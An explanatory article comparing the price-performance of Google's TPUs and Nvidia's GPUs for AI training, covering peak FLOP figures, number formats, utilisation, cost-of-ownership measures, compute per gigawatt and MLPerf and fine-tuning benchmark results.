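# Google TPU and Nvidia GPU price-performance for AI training, and how much the difference matters

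## What is being compared, and in which units

Developers train large AI models on specialised chips, thousands at a time. Most rely mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it also rents and, more recently, sells to other companies. Both kinds of chip do the same job at different costs, and estimates of the difference range from almost none to about sixfold.

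A chip's price-performance is the amount of computing work that a dollar buys. Suppose two companies each spend a billion dollars on computing for training, one on TPUs and the other on GPUs. How much more training does the TPU buyer get, and if it gets twice as much, would that outweigh starting a year later than its rival? Much of the disagreement about price-performance comes from people counting different kinds of work or different costs.

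### The chips and their suppliers

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. A GPU does this with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once, usually 2,500 to 5,000 according to Google Cloud's introductory guide *TPU architecture*. Because a GPU has to run many kinds of program, these units read their inputs from memory on the chip and store intermediate results there for each calculation.

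A TPU gives up that generality. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add cells that measures 128 by 128 in older generations and 256 by 256 in recent ones. The chip first loads the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into the cells, which hold them while the data stream in from one edge. Each cell multiplies the incoming value by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from its neighbour and passes the new sum to the next cell. Finished sums leave on the far side, and no partial sums go to memory along the way. SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit* points out that the array reaches full speed only when every cell is doing useful work. A matrix 100 columns wide on a 128-by-128 grid leaves 22% of the cells idle.

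The contrast with GPUs is weaker today than it appears in Google's guide. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues write in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) that most AI accelerators either had systolic arrays from the start or added them later. A buyer can therefore infer little about price-performance from the design of the arithmetic units.

Google does most of the design work on TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom helps with the later stages. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, according to *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023), a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Google buys the chips through Broadcom. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPU generations, and another to supply networking and other rack components up to 2031.

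For years outsiders could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Google now also places complete TPU systems in customers' own data centres and offers them through Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is buying 400,000 TPUs from Broadcom and renting 600,000 from Google, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025).

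Nvidia also designs its own chips and has TSMC make them, but it makes its money by selling them. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Many of these buyers rent the chips out, so a model developer may pay either Nvidia or a cloud company that bought the chips from Nvidia.

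Google's first TPU, announced in 2016, handled only inference, the running of finished models. Training began with the second generation.

| TPU generation | Year | Nvidia contemporary |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | V100 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | V100 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | A100 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | H100 |
| Trillium (TPU v6) | 2024 | H100, H200 |
| Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2025 | Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) |
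| TPU 8t (training), TPU 8i (inference) | announced 2026 | Rubin |

The chips in each pair are only roughly contemporary. Trillium came two years after the H100, and Ironwood became generally available about a year after Blackwell. Google's descriptions of Trillium also differ. Jouppi and colleagues leave it out of the training line because it focuses on inference, while Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists it for training as well. In mid-November 2026 that page still listed the eighth-generation TPU as "coming soon", whereas NVIDIA had announced that its Vera Rubin systems were shipping. Ironwood and Blackwell are therefore the newest pair of which outsiders can obtain both chips, and most current comparisons concern them.

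### Units of work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A model's training compute is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Many writers call the total "FLOPs" and the rate "FLOPS", which are easy to confuse. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A single TPU v5p, running at its top rate of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need about 22 years to do that much arithmetic.

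Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. Exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can express, and fraction bits set its precision. The 16-bit format BF16, which Google introduced with TPU v2, has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The older FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. BF16 covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format, which also has 8 exponent bits, but is precise to only two or three decimal digits. Google's engineers had found that neural networks need range more than precision. FP8 and FP4 use only 8 and 4 bits per number.

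Peak performance is the highest FLOP/s that a manufacturer states for a chip in a given number format. It can be calculated from the chip's design. TPU v2 had two arrays of 128 by 128 cells, and each cell did a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle. That is 65,536 operations per cycle, which at about 700 million cycles a second gives the stated peak of 46 trillion FLOP/s. Narrower formats usually raise the peak. Ironwood's is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, although TPU v5p's is the same in both. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) note in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that Ironwood lacks native FP4 arithmetic, which Blackwell has. A comparison must therefore use the format of the actual training run, because comparing Blackwell's FP4 peak with Ironwood's FP8 peak would overstate Nvidia's relative performance in any run that does not use FP4.

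No training run reaches peak performance, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips and power limits slow their clocks. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU, or utilisation) is the share of peak performance that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. Extra arithmetic, such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory, does not count. Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs, with wide variation between workloads.

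Large runs also lose time when hardware fails and training has to restart from a saved state. Goodput is the share of a run's time that produces lasting progress. Google reports 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, which spanned several data centres. Google Cloud uses the term more loosely and also counts delays in moving data as lost goodput. Those delays may already have lowered the utilisation figure, so multiplying utilisation by goodput can count the same loss twice. If a developer reports utilisation averaged over a whole run, including interruptions, goodput should be set to 1.

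The fastest links in a data centre connect only a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain. This domain has 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack and up to 9,216 in Google's Ironwood pod. A training run that needs more chips than its domain contains must send some of its traffic over a slower network, which may leave chips idle. The two counts are not directly comparable, because each Ironwood chip is linked directly to only six neighbours, in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and messages to distant chips must pass through others. Domain size affects price-performance indirectly, through utilisation and the cost of switches and cables.

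### The cost formula

Peak performance multiplied by utilisation and goodput gives the rate of useful work, and a count of such work is in effective FLOP. Dividing the cost of an hour by the useful work done in that hour gives

**cost per effective FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × utilisation × goodput)**

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Two hypothetical chips each have a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a goodput of 90%. Chip A costs $3 an hour and reaches 40% utilisation. It does 2 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, effective FLOP an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $11.6 million. Chip B costs $2 an hour but reaches only 30% utilisation, so the same run takes more chip-hours and costs $10.3 million, which is only 11% less even though Chip B's hourly price is 33% lower.

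Chip B's break-even utilisation, the level at which it costs the same per effective FLOP as chip A, is about 27%. This is chip A's 40% utilisation multiplied by two-thirds, the ratio of chip B's hourly cost to chip A's. Break-even utilisation is useful when prices are known better than utilisation, because a buyer need only judge whether the cheaper chip will stay above it.

Vendors and analysts quote price-performance advantages both as lower cost and as more work per dollar, and the percentages differ. A 50% lower cost for the same work means 100% more work per dollar, and a 30% lower cost means 43% more.

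The formula also treats every hour as an hour of training. Chips that sit idle between runs still cost money, and neither utilisation nor goodput accounts for that idle time. Customers can avoid most of this expense by renting by the hour, but not if they have signed a contract for several years.

### Which dollar

Google and Nvidia publish their chips' peak performance, and developers sometimes report utilisation. The hourly cost is harder to establish because it can be based on any of at least five prices.

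| Price | Who pays | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | The designer, to factories and parts makers | Production only |
| Procurement cost | Google, to Broadcom and other suppliers | Production and the suppliers' margins |
| Sale price | A customer, to Nvidia or to a seller of TPUs | All of the above and the seller's margin |
| Rental price | A customer, to a cloud company | Use of the chip, with building, power, staff and the cloud company's margin |
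| Total cost of ownership | The operator, spread over many bills | Purchase, servers, network, building, power and financing, per hour of operation |

A rental price can go straight into the formula, but a sale price first has to be spread over the chip's assumed life. A chip bought for $40,000 costs $1.14 an hour over four years and $0.76 over six, before power and other expenses. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years, while Jouppi and colleagues assume six years for TPUs when they spread out the carbon emissions from manufacturing. Using these different lifetimes in a price comparison would make the TPU look cheaper relative to the GPU, even if both chips lasted equally long.

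Total cost of ownership is the most complete of these measures, but outsiders have to estimate it, and for TPUs it comes in two versions. The internal cost is what an hour of a TPU costs Google, and the external cost is what it costs a customer, including Google's margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* explains that Nvidia's GPUs have only an external cost for the companies that train on them, because every buyer pays Nvidia's margin. In an inference test by Ibarra and colleagues, the same measurement gave Ironwood 50% more output per dollar than the B200 on external cost and 77% more on internal cost.

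Google's internal cost is thus close to a cost of production, though it includes Broadcom's margin, while Nvidia's sale price is what the market will pay. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its products sold for about four times what they cost to supply. Part of that margin covers research and development, an expense that Google also has for TPUs and that a procurement price excludes. That part is small, since all of Nvidia's operating expenses came to 8% of revenue, leaving 67% as operating profit.

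A comparison of network switches in the 2023 study by Patel and colleagues shows how much the choice of price can change a result. Connecting 4,096 chips took 48 of Google's optical switches or about 568 of Nvidia's. At the price Google paid its manufacturer and the price a customer paid Nvidia, one Google switch cost 3.2 to 3.5 times as much as one Nvidia switch, so Nvidia's full set cost about 3.5 times as much as Google's. At manufacturing cost for both, a Google switch cost 12.8 to 14 times as much, and Google's set cost 8 to 18% more than Nvidia's. Including the optical transceivers, of which Nvidia's network needs more, makes the two totals about equal or Google's lower, so most of Google's apparent advantage came from Nvidia's margin.

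The saving is still real, because a company that cannot make its own chips has to pay Nvidia's margin and Google avoids it. Comparing Google's internal cost with Nvidia's sale price is the right way to estimate how much training Google gets for its money relative to a rival that buys from Nvidia. A developer choosing between the two as a customer should compare what customers pay for each. An engineer asking which system takes fewer resources to build needs manufacturing costs, which neither company publishes.

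## What the specification sheets show

Specification sheets list a chip's peak FLOP/s, which is the first factor in the cost formula, and the memory and power that affect how much of that peak a training run can use. They don't list prices. TPUs trailed Nvidia's GPUs in peak performance for years, until Ironwood almost caught up with Blackwell. The newest chips, Google's TPU 8t and Nvidia's Rubin, are far apart again.

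### The chips side by side

The table gives peak speeds in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These are dense figures, which assume the chip performs every multiplication. Memory is the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and bandwidth is how fast the processor can read it. A dash means the chip has no native arithmetic in that format.

| Chip | Available | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (kW) |
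|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 0.28 | – | – | 32 | 1.2 | 0.4 (pod share) |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 0.46 | 0.46 | – | 96 | 2.8 | 0.6 (pod share) |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 2024 | 0.92 | – | – | 32 | 1.6 | not stated |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2.31 | 4.61 | – | 192 | 7.3 | 1.1 (pod share) |
| TPU 8t | announced April 2026 | not stated | not stated | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | not stated |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 80 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
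| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| B200 (in GB200) | 2024 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 192 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | not stated |

Most of the TPU figures come from Jouppi and colleagues. Trillium's come from Google Cloud's documentation, and TPU 8t's come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The Rubin row comes from NVIDIA's current product page, and the older GPU rows come from the company's published specifications. The GB200 entries also agree with the ratios in SemiAnalysis' study of Rubin, in which Rubin's dense peak is about 3.5 times GB200's in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times in 16-bit arithmetic.

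Specifications can change before a chip ships. At the CES trade fair, Nvidia promised a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s for Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

The power column mixes two measures. For GPUs, it shows the power limit of the chip alone. Google does not publish a comparable limit for Ironwood, so the TPU entries divide the power of a whole pod, which includes the host computers, by its number of chips. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reported that an Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW), which works out to 1.1 kW per chip. The v4 and v5p entries are scaled from this figure, using the relative power of older pods given by Jouppi and colleagues. A TPU v4 chip alone draws at most 192 watts, about half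 its share of the pod's power.

In BF16, the format that all these chips support, TPU v4 had 88% of the A100's peak throughput and arrived a year later. TPU v5p had only 46% of the H100's peak. Trillium had 93% of the H100's peak but less than half its memory. Ironwood has 92% of GB200's peak in both BF16 and FP8, about 91% of its memory bandwidth and the same amount of memory.

Patel and colleagues give three reasons for the early gap. Google accepted slower chips in exchange for hardware that failed less often. Until 2023 its main AI workload was recommendation models for search and advertising, which do less arithmetic per byte of data than language models. It also had few outside customers to attract with a high peak speed. Once language models became the main workload, Google enlarged the arrays of cells that do the arithmetic. Trillium's arrays have four times as many cells as v5p's.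 The chip has twice v5p's peak speed on the same manufacturing process, with a similar area of silicon and less power.

TPU 8t has 36% of Rubin's peak FP4 performance and 34% of its memory bandwidth, so the ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth is nearly the same in the two chips. If TPU 8t also cost about a third as much to run, the two would offer about the same peak performance per dollar. Comparing single chips is a poor way to judge value, because each company decides how much silicon and memory to put into one.

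### How peak figures mislead

The easiest way to overstate a GPU's speed is to quote its sparse figure. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a set pattern, such as two in every group of four weights, and this can double the stated peak. Training usually uses dense matrices, so the higher figure rarely applies to it. Nvidia lists Rubin at 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for FP4 inference, which its footnotes mark as sparse, and 35 × 10¹⁵ for FP4 training, which they mark as dense. Rubin is 4.0 times as fast as TPU 8t by the sparse figure and 2.8 times as fast by the dense one. At Rubin's launch, Tom's Hardware repeated a claim that it had five times GB200's inference performance, which compares Rubin's sparse 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with GB200's dense 10 × 10¹⁵. The gain is 3.5 times when both figures are dense.

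The word "chip" can also refer to different amounts of silicon. An H100 has one compute die (a single piece of silicon), while a B200 and a Rubin each have two in one package. Google's Ironwood also has two, where v5p had one, so its BF16 peak is five times v5p's per package but only 2.5 times per die. Nvidia once called its Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, and later went back to NVL72, counting packages. Dividing the rack's total performance by 144 gives the figure for one die, which is half that of a whole GPU package.

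Comparing speeds across different number formats causes larger errors. In its *Ironwood* announcement, Google said a pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, based on 42.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the pod and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for El Capitan. The pod's figure is a theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic, while El Capitan's is a measured speed in the 64-bit arithmetic that physical simulations need.

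How two AI chips compare depends on the number format. Rubin's FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, a much larger step than on the earlier chips. As a result, Rubin's peak is 3.8 times Ironwood's in FP8 but only 1.7 times Ironwood's in BF16. For Trillium, Google lists a peak of 1.84 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in INT8, an 8-bit integer format used mainly for inference. Putting that number in the FP8 column would make Trillium look like a close match for the H100 in a format that Trillium does not support. Ironwood was the first TPU with FP8 arithmetic, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025).

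Published speeds for the links between chips also differ in whether they count one direction or both. Jouppi and colleagues give Ironwood six links of 100 GB/s, or 600 GB/s in all, and note that they count only one direction. Nvidia's 1,800 GB/s for a Blackwell GPU counts both, so the GPU's links appear three times as fast as Ironwood's but are 1.5 times as fast when counted the same way. Google's own figures are inconsistent, since its documentation for Trillium gives 800 GB/s and counts both directions.

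### Peak and sustained clock speed

A stated peak assumes a fixed clock speed, but modern GPUs slow their clocks when they approach a power or temperature limit. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest maker of AI GPUs, calculate their peaks with the highest clock speed the chip can reach, even if it holds that speed only briefly.

Nvidia's B200 has a higher peak speed when it is allowed more power. Its FP8 peak is 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a GB200 rack, where its limit is 1.2 kW, and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the standard eight-GPU server, where its limit is 1 kW.

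Chips sustain their highest speeds in tests that only multiply large matrices of convenient shapes, because no data moves between chips and the arithmetic units rarely wait for memory. Patel and colleagues report that in such tests Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, reached about 80% of its peak speed, Blackwell reached 70 to 80%, and AMD's MI300 series reached 50 to 70%. Whole training runs reach a much lower percentage of peak speed.

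Even these tests can overstate a chip's speed. A transistor uses most of its power when it switches between 0 and 1. If a tester fills the matrices with zeros, few transistors switch, the chip stays cool and the clock can run faster than it would with real data. A fair test uses numbers similar to those in a neural network.

GB200 sustains 3.5 to 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8 at 70 to 80% of its peak. Ironwood would match that at 76 to 87% of its own peak, so GB200's lead on paper would disappear if Google's stated peak were modestly more realistic than Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues expect such a difference because Google designed TPUs mainly for itself and had little to gain from an inflated number. They also suggest, more charitably, that Nvidia manages clock speeds better and so feels able to advertise the maximum. Incentives are weaker evidence than a test of both chips on the same matrices,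 and Google's have changed now that it sells TPUs to other companies.

### Computing per gigawatt

Electricity supply limits how many chips a company can run, no matter how much it will pay for them. Patel and colleagues call power Google's main bottleneck in deploying TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues write that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost. Developers often describe their computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), which is meaningful only if a gigawatt of TPUs does about as much work as a gigawatt of GPUs.

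Google's own figures show how much TPUs have improved on this measure. Jouppi and colleagues divide each pod's peak performance by its thermal design power, the maximum heat its cooling must handle. With TPU v2 set at 1, TPU v4 scores 4.9, v5p 5.2 and Ironwood 29.3. Ironwood scores 5.6 times as high as v5p, but a factor of 2 comes from the change to FP8, so a developer who trains in BF16 on both chips gains a factor of 2.8.

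Jouppi and colleagues also report carbon emissions per operation actually performed. The emissions from electricity fell 3.7-fold between the same two generations. If the electricity was equally clean in both cases, performance per watt in real use rose by the same factor. This is better evidence than the peak ratio because it reflects what the chips did in service. All these comparisons are between TPUs.

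For a comparison with GPUs, Vladimir Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers a short calculation. Anthropic had announced a contract for "up to one million TPUs" and "over a gigawatt" of capacity. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was to hold about 400,000 GB200 chips in its one-gigawatt phase. In FP8 the totals are

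**TPUs: 1,000,000 × 4.6 × 10¹⁵ = 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s**

**GPUs: 400,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ = 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s**

If both sites use exactly one gigawatt, the TPUs provide 2.3 times as much peak performance. Nesov rounds this to "about 2x".

The 2.3 figure is a ceiling because the contract says "up to" a million chips, which may mean fewer, and "over" a gigawatt, which means more power. The number of chips is the smaller concern, since the purchase and rental that Patel and colleagues describe add up to the full million.

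Power matters more. At the pod's rate of 1.1 kW per chip, a million Ironwoods draw almost 1.1 GW before cooling. Adding 10% for cooling and losses brings the total to about 1.2 GW, which is also how Nesov reads "over a gigawatt" elsewhere in the post. The advantage then falls to 1.9.

The advantage could be smaller still, because the gigawatt of TPUs and the gigawatt of GPUs may not cover the same things. Abilene's figure works out at 2.5 kW per GPU. A GB200 rack of 72 GPUs draws about 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per GPU, so the site total includes another 50% for the wider network, cooling and reserves. If an Ironwood site needed the same 50% on top of its pods, the advantage would be 1.4. That is probably too low, because Google's pod figure already includes links among 9,216 chips, which a GPU site must provide outside its racks. A reasonable range for FP8 is 1.4 to 1.9. Nesov attributes the difference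 to TSMC making Ironwood on a newer process than Blackwell.

The next table extends the calculation to other formats and chips, in units of 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt. It uses 1.2 GW per million Ironwoods, Nesov's figure of 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, and Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW data centre.

| Chip | Chips per GW | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 670,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | – |
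| GB200 | 400,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ironwood | 830,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 | – |
| Rubin | 400,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

Ironwood's advantage over GB200 disappears if the GPU owner can train in FP4, because Ironwood has to do the same work at its FP8 rate. Rubin provides 1.8 times as much FP8 performance per gigawatt as Ironwood, but slightly less BF16 performance. Rubin's row is also the most optimistic, because Nvidia assumes a data centre built to its own blueprint.

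TPU 8t should narrow the difference. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it delivers about twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If that comparison is between FP4 on the new chip and FP8 on the old one, TPU 8t provides roughly 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt in FP4, a little over half of Rubin's figure. ServeTheHome adds that some training operations cannot use FP4, which reduces the format's benefit on either chip.

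An advantage per watt translates only partly into an advantage per dollar. Nesov puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia-based computing at $9 billion to $11 billion. Servers and networking account for $6 billion to $7 billion of that, and the rest goes to the building, electricity and maintenance. More efficient chips directly reduce this remainder, but their effect on server and networking costs depends on the chips' price.

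### Google's claims of improvement between generations

Google publishes performance-per-dollar ratios, but only between its own chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say that TPU 8t delivers "up to 2.7x" Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training. They do not give the model, number format or prices used to calculate the ratio.

The ratio of TPU 8t's FP4 peak to Ironwood's FP8 peak is also 2.7. The claim would therefore follow from the specification sheet alone if the two chips cost the same per hour and the work used the fastest format on each. Google Cloud compares the same two formats when it advertises nearly three times the computing performance per pod. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units. If they mean relative to FP8, TPU 8t's FP8 peak is about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 37% above Ironwood's. A developer who trains in FP8 would then need a lower price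 or much better utilisation to see a 2.7-fold gain. Some improvement in utilisation is plausible because TPU 8t has twice Ironwood's link bandwidth inside a pod and up to four times as much between pods.

The size of the gain also depends on which earlier chip is used for comparison. Google Cloud credits Trillium with 4.7 times the peak of TPU v5e, a small and cheap member of the fifth generation. Trillium's peak is 2.0 times that of v5p, the version for large training runs. Google Cloud also describes Ironwood as four times as fast per chip as Trillium, although its BF16 peak is only 2.5 times as high. The Next Platform considers v5p the better baseline for Ironwood too for training.

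None of these ratios compares a TPU with a GPU. That would take a comparison of the two on the same work at known prices, plus Nvidia's improvement over the same period. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 would need. If a Rubin GPU costs twice as much per hour as a GB200, Nvidia's performance per dollar doubles, and a 2.7-fold gain for TPUs widens Google's advantage by about a third. If the hourly price stays the same, Nvidia's performance per dollar quadruples and Google's advantage shrinks. Google also sets the rental prices of both TPUs in its ratio, so it can raise the ratio by charging more for Ironwood.

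## What benchmarks on both kinds of chip show

A benchmark that runs the same job on both kinds of chip measures the combined effect of peak performance and utilisation. Few public tests do this for training, and most report only how long the job took, so a buyer has to add prices to compare work per dollar. In the newest tests, Ironwood is somewhat slower per chip than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs but does more work per dollar because it is cheaper. The size of that advantage depends almost as much on software as on the chips.

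### Early comparisons

In 2018, researchers directly compared the cost of training on the two chips. DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition, ranked entries by the cloud bill for training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. Google's TPU v2 entries that April were cheaper than the best entries on Nvidia's V100. The start-up RiseML trained a similar classifier on four TPU v2 chips and on four V100s. The speeds were nearly equal, so training cost less on the TPUs because their rental price was lower.

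Later comparisons mostly left out the price. Wang and Selvan reported in *Google demonstrates leading performance in latest MLPerf Benchmarks* that TPU v4 set speed records in four of the six tests Google entered. In a 2023 paper, Google's engineers put TPU v4 at 1.2 to 1.7 times the speed of Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size. TPU v4's peak speed is only 88% of the A100's, so it must have used 1.4 to 1.9 times as large a share of its peak as the A100 did. The speed comparison came from TPU v4's designer, and Nvidia had by then replaced the A100 with the H100.

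### MLPerf Training

The main public benchmark for training is MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons publishes about twice a year. Each entrant trains a prescribed model until it reaches a target quality, and the score is the time this takes. The entrants are chip designers, server makers and cloud companies, and most use Nvidia's chips. In the November 2026 round (v6.1), 80% of entries in the main division ran on Nvidia hardware, according to NVIDIA (2026). Koparkar (2026) notes in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that only Nvidia's platform had results on all seven tests.

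The June round (v6.0) did not help compare TPUs with GPUs on large language models. Google's statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) describes an entry that spanned several "NVLink domains". NVLink connects Nvidia GPUs, so Google had entered the round with Nvidia GPUs.

Google submitted ten results in November, four using its Ironwood TPU and six using Nvidia GPUs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Three of the Ironwood results are for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China with 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, so only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. MLCommons (2026) describes it as the largest model in the suite.

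The table shows how long each system took on DeepSeek-V3. The last column multiplies the time by the number of chips.

| Chip | Round | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | November | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
| Ironwood | November | 4,096 | 2.62 | 179 |
| Ironwood | November | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |
| GB300 | November | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| GB300 | November | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
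| GB300 | November | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 |
| GB300 | November | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Rubin | November | 256 | 16.12 | 69 |
| Rubin | November | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| GB300 | June | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| GB300 | June | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| GB300 | June | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

Only the entries with 8,192 chips allow a comparison at equal size within one round. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an analysis by the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, reports that GB300's time in those entries was about 10% shorter than Ironwood's. Ironwood therefore ran at about 90% of GB300's speed, and its peak FP8 performance is 92% of GB300's. If both trained in FP8, they used nearly the same share of their peak performance. The cloud company CoreWeave used an 8-bit format for its June entries on GB300.

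When a fixed job is divided among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, so chip-hours rise with cluster size. GB300 needed 52% more chip-hours with 8,192 chips than with 1,024. A frontier run gives each chip more work per step than these short tests do, so the smaller entries may be a better guide to it. Ironwood's smallest entry had 2,048 chips. If GB300 could go from 1,024 chips to 2,048 with no loss of efficiency, it would finish in 4.0 minutes, and Ironwood would have 80% of its speed. The true figure for pretraining is probably between 80% and 90%.

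Rubin completed the test in half as many chip-hours as GB300, though Rubin's peak FP8 speed is 3.5 times as high. It did about 2.4 times as much work per chip-hour as Ironwood, less than the 3.8-fold difference in their FP8 peaks. TPU 8t, Google's competitor to Rubin, has no result on this test.

Five months of software work reduced the times by more than the difference between the chips. The best GB300 result with 8,192 chips fell from 2.02 minutes in June to 1.53 in November. Ironwood's time of 1.70 minutes would have won the June round. Hardwareluxx attributes gains of 20 to 85% on unchanged Nvidia hardware to software, depending on the model. It cautions against reading the rankings as a comparison of chips alone, because servers, networks and tuning also affect them.

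The longest Ironwood run on DeepSeek-V3 lasted five minutes, so the test barely reflects the hardware failures that reduce goodput in a run of several months. Entrants also choose what to submit, and Google submitted Ironwood results for only two of the seven models.

MLCommons publishes each MLPerf entry's training time but not its cost, which would be difficult to add because many entrants have no hourly price to report. Dell and Fujitsu sell servers, Nvidia used its own supercomputer for the largest entry, and Google does not disclose what an hour of Ironwood costs it. DAWNBench could rank entries by cost because its entrants rented machines at public prices.

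### Google's advice on fair benchmarking

Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends that buyers keep the model constant, measure tokens per second per chip and divide by the chip's cost. It also recommends repeating the measurement on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 chips and subtracting time lost to faults.

Much of this advice is sound, though it also suits a company whose chips are slower but cheaper. Google Cloud's advice on choosing a model is more contestable. It warns against testing TPUs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whose attention heads are 64 numbers wide. (Attention relates each token in a language model to earlier ones, splitting the work among parallel heads.) Heads that narrow leave most of a recent TPU's 256-by-256 grid multiplying zeros, which Ibarra and colleagues calculate limits the two matrix multiplications in attention to 25% of peak speed.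 A width of 128, as in Meta's Llama 3 8B, raises the limit to 50%. The narrower head barely reduces performance on an H100 or B200.

Google Cloud suggests testing with models designed for the chip, such as Google's own Gemma 4. This is reasonable for a developer that trains its models from scratch, because it can choose widths that suit its hardware. A customer adapting an existing model cannot change the width without retraining, so for that customer the mismatch is a real disadvantage of using TPUs.

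### Fine-tuning Gemma 4 on TPU v5p and H100

*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, June 2026) reports what a complete training job cost on each kind of chip. The researchers trained the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They used about 10,000 examples and ran the job once on four TPU v5p chips and once on two H100s.

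| | Four TPU v5p | Two H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price per hour | $16.80 | $22.12 |
| Training time (hours) | 3.34 | 5.39 |
| Tokens per second | 763 | 486 |
| Total cost | $56.11 | $119.23 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 191 | 243 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $4.20 | $11.06 |

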